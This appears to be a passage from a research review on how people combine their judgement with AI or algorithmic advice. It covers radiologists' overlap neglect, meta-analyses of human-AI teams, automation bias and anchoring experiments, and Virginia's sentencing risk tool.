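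Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. They model knowledge as a pool of clues, some of which the person and the AI share. Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative clues about some quantity and no other information. Without the AI, the doctor's average squared error is then 1/10, or 0.100, in suitable units. The table gives the errors when the doctor already has three quarters of the AI's clues.

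| AI's clues | Shared with the doctor | AI alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who combines perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor slightly less accurate, because its one new clue doesn't make up for the three that the doctor counts twice. The second AI helps, even though the same share of its clues overlaps with the doctor's. The third is about as accurate alone as the doctor who uses it, and a slightly better AI would be more accurate than the doctor using it. So in this model, improving the AI can turn harmful advice into useful advice, and later make the person's contribution harmful. People could delay that last stage by learning to use the advice better.

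The model assumes that people ignore the overlap but otherwise give the AI's answer full weight. Its thresholds would be different for people who also give the AI's answer too little weight, as radiologists seem to do.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured these mistakes in professional radiologists. The 227 participants came mostly from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed old chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, giving a probability for each possible finding and saying whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

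The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It had no access to a patient's clinical history, which here included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This context can greatly affect the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area on the lung may well be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and the clinical history, which gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with history, the X-ray with AI predictions, and all three. In the largest of three designs, 159 radiologists each read a different set of 15 patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one.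 In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The second and third designs let the researchers see how a radiologist's belief about a particular patient changed with the AI's prediction.

Most of the findings had no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. A statistical combination of the participants' reports and the AI's predictions had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

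When participants could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But on average their assessments came no closer to the experts' answers and took about 4% longer. Clinical history did reduce the average distance from the experts' answers, by 4.0%. The experts had also seen the history, which could explain some of that improvement, although the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues used other participants' assessments as the standard.

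The average effect of AI help combines gains in some cases with losses in others. With AI help, radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability of being present, but did worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, but did worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

### Which mistake explains the losses

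Underweighting alone can't explain the losses. Someone who gives the AI's evidence too little weight moves their belief in the right direction, but not far enough. If their decision changes, it changes to the one they would have made by using the evidence ideally. For advice to make decisions worse, the person must overreact or move in the wrong direction.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows for both underweighting and neglect of overlap. In logarithms, so that multiplying by likelihood ratios becomes addition, it is

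log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without AI).

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and uses the AI's likelihood ratio conditional on what they already know. Someone who neglects the overlap between the AI's information and their own uses the AI's overall likelihood ratio instead. The researchers fitted versions of the model with and without this neglect. The version with complete neglect fit the data much better, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for two alternatives.

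In the best version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and treated it as if it were independent of their own. In the pneumonia example, these weights would give about 44%, which is far too low if the evidence is independent, but close to the right answer if the AI's evidence contains all of the doctor's. In the example with the suspicious X-ray and the medium answer, underweighting the AI's evidence makes the mistake smaller, but the radiologists would still move from 50% up to 57% when they should move down to 33%.

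The researchers also sorted assessments by how neglecting overlap should affect them. They compared the change in belief that would come from treating the AI as independent with the change an ideal user would make. A negative number in the last column means radiologists with AI came closer to the experts' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change from treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Expected effect of AI help | Observed change in distance |
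|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than ideal | 25.1% | Better | −0.095 |
| Right direction, larger than ideal | 52.4% | Unclear | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | Worse | +0.042 |

The gains in the first group and the losses in the other two nearly cancel out, which fits the lack of an average effect. The fitted model predicts the right direction in all three groups, but smaller effects than the experiment found.

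Neglect of overlap explains the radiologists' behaviour better than a fear of missing something does, though the researchers hadn't registered this modelling in advance. Radiologists who feared missing something would raise their probability when the AI's was higher and ignore the AI's when it was lower. But these radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and they benefited most clearly in those cases.

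Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without AI, which is called selective automation. They leave open whether training or longer experience would change this conclusion.

### Who gains, and what experience changes

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used the same radiologists' data but measured yes-or-no accuracy across 15 findings, whereas the main analysis by Agarwal and colleagues covers two broad ones. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. This gain of about five correct assessments per thousand hardly changes the overall conclusion.

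Martin also found that radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it, as one might expect. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. When this gap was one standard deviation smaller, improvement was about half a percentage point greater. It makes sense that people use advice better when they know how reliable their own judgement is. But the evidence is fairly fragile, because the association was no longer statistically significant when Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately within ten ranges of confidence.

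Experience in a real hospital also changes how people respond to an AI, though not necessarily how well they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the tool's flags, but by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have learned that the tool deserved more weight, or they may have checked it less carefully.

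### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether combining people with AI usually helps. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

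On average across the studies, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

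In the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained another 4 by always following it, because their overrides created more errors than they fixed. In the bird task, overrides fixed 17 more errors per 100 cases than they created, and people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity.

The same pattern appeared across the experiments. The combination of person and AI beat either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Results also differed by type of task. When people chose among fixed options, as judges and radiologists do, combinations did worse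 than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created text or images, for example, combinations did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant.

The right baseline depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law requires a person to decide, comparing people who use the AI with people alone shows whether to provide it. If the organisation could also let the AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is with people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. This standard is demanding because the organisation may not know beforehand which is better.

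Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so the first figure may be too high. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

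Averages can also hide how people use the advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions alone or with an AI's answer and explanation. People with AI did better on average than either people or AI alone, but they did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it. In separate data, people who could converse with a language model did better even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, so these losses may not occur in that kind of use.

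### Would feedback help?

People are unlikely to learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether its answers or their own were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of the experiments in the 2024 review gave people no chance to learn this. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least one condition.

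In a reanalysis first released in December 2025, Berger and colleagues compared results with and without this feedback. They again measured results against whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

| Condition | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
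| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern suggests that explanations help once people can check them against outcomes. This would explain why Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no overall benefit from explanations. However, the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways. The reanalysis is a good reason to run experiments that randomize feedback, but it doesn't establish that feedback produces complementarity.

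Feedback would also be harder to provide in court than in a laboratory. A judge would see the results of some lenient overrides but not of harsh ones (the selective labels problem), and could be misled about when to trust the tool.

### Why no simple rule is always safe

Replacing the person's judgement about the advice with a fixed rule, such as averaging the person's and the algorithm's probabilities, might avoid these mistakes. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that such rules have a serious limit, even when both the person and the algorithm are perfectly calibrated.

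Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Two or more predictors each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a decision. The rule is reliable if its accuracy never falls below that of the least accurate predictor, whatever the cases are like. Peng and colleagues prove that every reliable rule must always follow the same predictor, except possibly when another predictor is certain, meaning that its probability is exactly 0% or 100%. (If the chosen predictor's probability is exactly 50%, the rule can give either answer, but it must always give the same one.)

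An example with 34 patients, based on a construction in their proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | 12 | 0 |

Both the doctor and the algorithm are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives five patients a 60% probability of having the disease, and three of them have it. If both diagnose the disease whenever they give a probability above 50%, each gets 29 of the 34 patients right. The six patients who have the disease each get 60% from one and 20% from the other. Averaging gives these patients 40%, so it misses all six and gets only 28 of the 34 right. Following whichever of the two is more confident gives the same result, because 20% is further from 50% than 60%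 is.

Calibration describes each predictor separately. The doctor's 60% is correct on average, but the disease is always present when the AI's probability is 20% and never present when it is 0%. Someone with records of both predictions alongside the outcomes could diagnose all 34 patients correctly. Applying Bayes' rule requires the same kind of knowledge, because it uses the AI's likelihood ratio given what the doctor already knows.

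The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of cases, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues point out that fixed rules can do well if the predictions are independent, or if there are data on how they relate to each other and to outcomes. The theorem also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the goal is to minimise the average squared error of the probabilities, averaging them is always at least as good as using the worse predictor.

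The exception for certainty allows limited teamwork, in which one side decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. In the example, following the doctor except when the AI's probability is 0% gets 31 patients right, more than either does alone. But the guarantee requires real certainty, and even a calibrated probability of 95% isn't enough. A doctor who feels certain is sometimes wrong, so a hospital that adopted this rule would still need to check how often the corrections were right.

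## Why people miss the algorithm's mistakes

A person has to notice an algorithm's mistakes to correct them. In experiments where an AI gives some wrong answers, doctors, nurses and recruiters often accept those answers, and they also reject many correct ones.

Suppose software marks possible blood clots on a scan. If the software wrongly marks a clot and the radiologist reports it as a result, researchers call this a commission error. If the software misses a real clot and the radiologist overlooks it as a result, this is an omission error. Both are forms of automation bias. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and algorithm aversion is one cause.

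An overall agreement rate can't distinguish between these mistakes. In the invented example below, doctors A and B each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | A: 76, B: 64 | A: 4, B: 16 |
| Doctor rejects the AI | A: 4, B: 16 | A: 16, B: 4 |

Suppose doctors A and B each decide 100 cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. Both doctors agree with the AI in 80 cases, but A makes 92 correct decisions and B makes only 68. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know how often each doctor follows correct advice (95% for A, 80% for B) and how often each rejects wrong advice (80% for A, 20% for B). A doctor relies on the AI appropriately only if both rates are high.

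In this table, a doctor who would have reached the AI's wrong answer alone still counts as following it, so many experiments also collect answers given without the AI. A hospital that only logs how staff respond to alerts will miss omission errors, because the log has no entry for a patient the software failed to flag.

### Where the two ideas come from

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1996 description of this bias, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka wrote of people using automation as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Doctors do this too. In a 2004 study of mammograms, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice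 in 33% to 48% of cases.

In the best-known paper on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than the human alternative (described in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Other experiments found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. So people have no fixed tendency to trust algorithms too much or too little.

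### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI breaking down. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They saw an AI recommendation for each recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

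Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Requiring an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they rely on advice.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers, but they did worse than people working unaided. The unaided figure comes from the group that had to give a first answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers didn't become significantly less accurate, even with the mismatched pictures, so harder recordings can't easily explain the decline.

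In the last block, participants who formed a judgement first got 52% of their final answers correct, compared with 65% for the others. The researchers had predicted that forming a judgement first would improve accuracy.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without being prompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

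Some of this deference was reasonable, given what the participants had heard about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree in about 27 of 100 cases, and the AI would be right in 24 of those. A physician who believed the 96% figure would have good reason to switch after almost every disagreement, even if they had answered before seeing the AI's answer.

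The number of disagreements should eventually have made the physician suspicious. In a block of ten, they would expect about three disagreements with a 96% accurate AI, four or five with a 60% accurate one, and seven or eight with one that was always wrong. Four or five is easy to put down to bad luck, but seven or eight is harder to explain that way. Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI also fell across both groups, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

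The trial is good evidence that trained people can miss even a complete failure. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in hospitals, where an AI is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases and physicians can examine the patient.

### Rare errors and shared errors

An AI in regular use should make far fewer mistakes than this one did, but rare mistakes can be harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer doubts 80% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is 80% accurate, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer doubts 160 of those errors and 80 right answers, so a third of the doubts are mistaken. If the AI is 98% accurate, it makes only 20 errors. The reviewer doubts 16 of those and 98 right answers, so about six in seven doubts are mistaken.

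The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but learns from experience with the better AI to ignore their doubts. Their attention may also drift when nothing seems to go wrong for weeks. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on clinicians' watchfulness for reasons like these.

People also tend to miss errors they would make themselves. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses which of a patient's records to read and then predicts whether the patient will die. The researchers asked intensive-care clinicians to review 72 of its predictions of death within 90 days, deliberately including many wrong ones (33). Three clinicians reviewed each prediction, and in 84% of reviews they judged the prediction at least defensible. In 20 of the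 33 wrong cases, at least two of the three clinicians had also made the wrong prediction.

The clinicians' review offered little protection in cases that misled both them and the agent. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. Nobody can foresee every death, so a defensible prediction can still turn out wrong.

Pairing an AI with people who are good at the cases it gets wrong may not prevent mistakes, because its advice can mislead them on those cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment its writers ran with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs,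 or with both the prediction and the notes.

The researchers measured how well participants' ratings distinguished emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that participants rated emergencies as no more worrying than other cases, and a larger loss means that they rated emergencies as less worrying. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

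The algorithm struggled with cases that participants found easy on their own, so they had the knowledge to catch its errors. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants assessed patients, rather than how hard they tried. Their figures come from the AI's best and worst predictions, and they deliberately include cases where a tool fails, so the results show how much damage a bad prediction can do, but not how often a hospital should expect it.

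### Anchoring and time pressure

A prediction can change an assessment by anchoring it, which means that a number someone sees early pulls their later judgement towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured this in 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's predictions. In each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image for half of the images.

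These estimates matter because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. Unlike the heart-sound trial, this experiment used a real model with its own errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the experts' average distance from the true percentage from about 14 points to 12. But in 67 cases, an expert using the AI crossed the 25% line, where the decision changes, to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Advice can therefore reduce average error while making more decisions wrong than it corrects.

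Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates made with the AI. The rate at which experts accepted wrong advice must be higher, because much of the advice was right. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, the experts would have seen wrong advice 112 times and made a harmful change in 34% of those cases. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image.

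A simple formula describes anchoring:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate.

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means copying it. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that experts gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to their own earlier one. If an expert correctly puts an image at 20% and the AI wrongly puts it at 40%, a weight of 0.44 on the AI moves the expert to about 29%. That is on the wrong side of the cutoff, even though the expert never fully accepted the AI's answer.

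A weight near one half can be reasonable, since it often makes sense to average two independent estimates of similar quality. Part of that weight may also come from the experts taking a second look, which could bring them closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate prediction, even without the AI. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's prediction when it was less accurate than their own estimate, though they gave it less weight.

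Under time pressure, experts gave the AI's advice more weight (0.48 instead of 0.41), but harmful changes were no more common, with 19 in each condition. The harmful changes made under time pressure were further from the truth, by 28 points instead of 19, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance. A countdown also isn't much like a real backlog. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which would protect them from bad advice but could also make them miss out on good advice.

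### Less effort with a better tool

People may also check less because checking takes effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who sees an AI's signal of whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can act on the signal or spend effort C to find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the signal is right with probability P, acting on it is worth P on average, while checking is worth 1 − C. So the recruiter checks only when P is below 1 − C.

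The signal s is a number between 0 and 1, and a measures how precise the AI is. For good candidates the signal has density a·s^(a−1), which is concentrated near 1 when a is large. For bad candidates the density is a·(1 − s)^(a−1), which is concentrated near 0. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the candidate is good = (s / (1 − s))^(a−1).

With C = 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever the AI's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The model then gives these results:

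| Precision a | Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases the recruiter checks | Accuracy of the recruiter with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, improving the AI's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter stops checking many cases. But to keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumed that checking always reveals the truth, which is why a useless AI leads to perfect decisions in the model.

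The accompanying experiment shows how far real checking falls short of that. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, and scored their choices against results from an international test of adult skills. He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, a tool that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or answers that were always correct. The two imperfect tools were real algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier study. Dell'Acqua chose them for their accuracy and told the recruiters how accurate their tool was.

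The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check and the last 32 applications, which followed 12 for practice. The figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Help | Correct decisions | AI advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Always correct | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

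Recruiters with the 85% tool clearly spent less time on each application than those with the 75% tool. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the 75% tool did better, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

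Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions also described the 85% tool more favorably, which may have affected how recruiters behaved. Collins adds that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done better if they had always followed it.

The figures in the table support that point. These recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations. Since their accuracy was 74%, they must have rejected about 18 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones, and accepted 7 wrong ones. So they made more than twice as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice. Recruiters whose AI was always correct still rejected about 15% of its answers, although they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time. The recruiters may have been less attentive with a better tool, but most of their avoidable errors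 came from trusting it too little.

### Why some professionals are harder to sway

Studies of judges find little sign that they blindly defer to algorithms. The Dane County judge departed from the recommendation in nearly a quarter of hearings. Judges in Virginia who received risk scores for sentencing used them less over time, according to Lee and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues found that an algorithm's scores had even less influence on university admissions. Officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score to show. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

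People can resist a score without noticing its errors. An admissions officer who ignores every score avoids being misled by the wrong ones but also loses the benefit of the accurate ones. Lee and colleagues summarise better evidence that people can detect errors, from a study of a child-welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Workers there were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

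Part of the difference may come from information that the person has and the algorithm lacks. A hotline worker has heard the caller's allegation, and a judge has heard the defence lawyer, so either may have a specific reason to think a score is wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had only the recording, its pictures and a few facts about the patient, so they had nothing else to consult if they disagreed with the AI.

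The kind of question probably matters as well. A heart sound is normal or abnormal, and the AI answered exactly that question. An admissions score only predicts whether someone will be admitted. Officers also read essays and think about the class as a whole, so they can agree with the prediction and still decide the other way.

Timing can also make people ignore a tool. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) draws on interviews with clinicians about software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians often found the software's predictions too late to help and disliked getting a score without an explanation. One doubted that a score of 90% rather than 10% would make any difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, notes that clinicians often dismiss correct advice that contradicts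 their first impression and accept wrong advice that fits it. But having a first impression doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, since many participants in the heart-sound trial gave up answers they had already formed.

These explanations are hard to separate because the laboratory experiments and the field studies differ in all of these ways at once. An experiment could keep the task the same and vary only one of these differences. For example, if private information helps judges catch the algorithm's mistakes, a judge who decides from the file alone should follow wrong recommendations more often than one who also hears from the defence lawyer.

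## How other aims and fear of blame change the use of a score

A judge can believe a risk score completely and still override the recommendation that comes with it. The score estimates what a defendant will do, but the decision also depends on how bad it would be to jail someone harmless or to release someone who then commits a crime. Judges may weigh these outcomes differently from the officials who wrote the recommendation, and they may also worry about which mistakes the public will blame them for.

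### The risk at which a judge detains

Let p be the probability that a defendant will offend if released. Let Cd be the cost of detaining someone who would have been harmless, and Cm the cost of releasing someone who offends. Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cd, because there is a 1 − p chance that they were harmless. Releasing them has an expected cost of pCm. A judge who wants the lower expected cost therefore detains when

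pCm > (1 − p)Cd, which is the same as p > Cd/(Cd + Cm).

If Cd is 1 and Cm is 3, the threshold is 25%, so the judge detains a defendant with a 30% risk. Suppose Cm consists entirely of blame, and a recommendation to release halves that blame because the judge can say they followed official advice. Cm then falls to 1.5, the threshold rises to 40%, and the judge releases the same defendant on the same score.

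| Situation | Cd | Cm | Threshold | Defendant with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 3 | 25% | Detained |
| Release recommended, which halves the blame for a bad release | 1 | 1.5 | 40% | Released |
| Detention recommended, which doubles the blame for a bad release | 1 | 6 | 14% | Detained |
| Young defendant, whom the judge thinks jail would harm twice as much | 2 | 3 | 40% | Released |

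The effect is smaller if the judge also cares about victims. If half of the original Cm came from concern for them, halving the blame lowers Cm only to 2.25 and raises the threshold to 31%.

The judges in the second and fourth rows use the same threshold, one to protect their reputation and the other to avoid harming a young person. A record of scores and decisions would look the same for both.

### Virginia's plan to divert low-risk offenders

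In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk tool to find the ones least likely to reoffend. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, courts across the state began using a revised version in July 2002.

The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines, but not people with violent convictions. It predicted whether they would have a new felony conviction within three years of release. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points added for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison.

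If the score was below a cutoff, the judge's paperwork recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter jail sentence. The judge could still choose the usual sentence without explaining why, because that sentence also complied with the guidelines.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the risk assessment tool, but that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Their 2019 draft describes the methods in detail, but some of its results differ from those in the published version.

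The researchers tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendation by comparing defendants whose scores were just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. These defendants should be very similar, except that only those below the cutoff got the recommendation. In the 2019 draft, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Defendants' ages, earlier convictions and other characteristics didn't change suddenly at the cutoff, so officials probably weren't adjusting scores to get the recommendation they wanted.

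But judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases. They also diverted 16% of the defendants who had no such recommendation.

The comparison at the cutoff can't show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall, because judges may have become harsher towards people just above it. The researchers therefore also used difference-in-differences, measuring how outcomes changed for eligible defendants after July 2002 and subtracting the change for defendants the tool didn't cover. For example, if incarceration had risen by 3 points in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated effect would be 1 point.

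In Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 appendix to the published version, the actual estimate was a rise of 1.0 point (standard error 0.8), so there was no clear change. The 2019 draft helps explain why. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, but about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The state had designed the tool only to encourage leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

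Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime even with the same number of people locked up. But the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, from about 12%. The rise was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval (about −0.3 to 1.9 points, calculated from the standard error) is consistent with at most a very small fall. The 2019 draft reported a significant rise of about one point, but the published finding is better described as a lack of improvement than as evidence of harm.

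One reason may be that the tool didn't predict very well. Its AUC, given in the appendix, was 0.579. The researchers' own model used more information and a more complex method, but reached only 0.591. They think the AUC is low partly because the tool covers only people with fairly similar, less serious offences, who are harder to tell apart.

They also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but found no sign of this. In the 2019 draft, defendants just above the cutoff, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven.

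### Leniency towards young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac also attribute the lack of improvement to judges' reluctance to lock up young people. In the 2019 draft, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and sentence under the guidelines, whether or not diversion was recommended.

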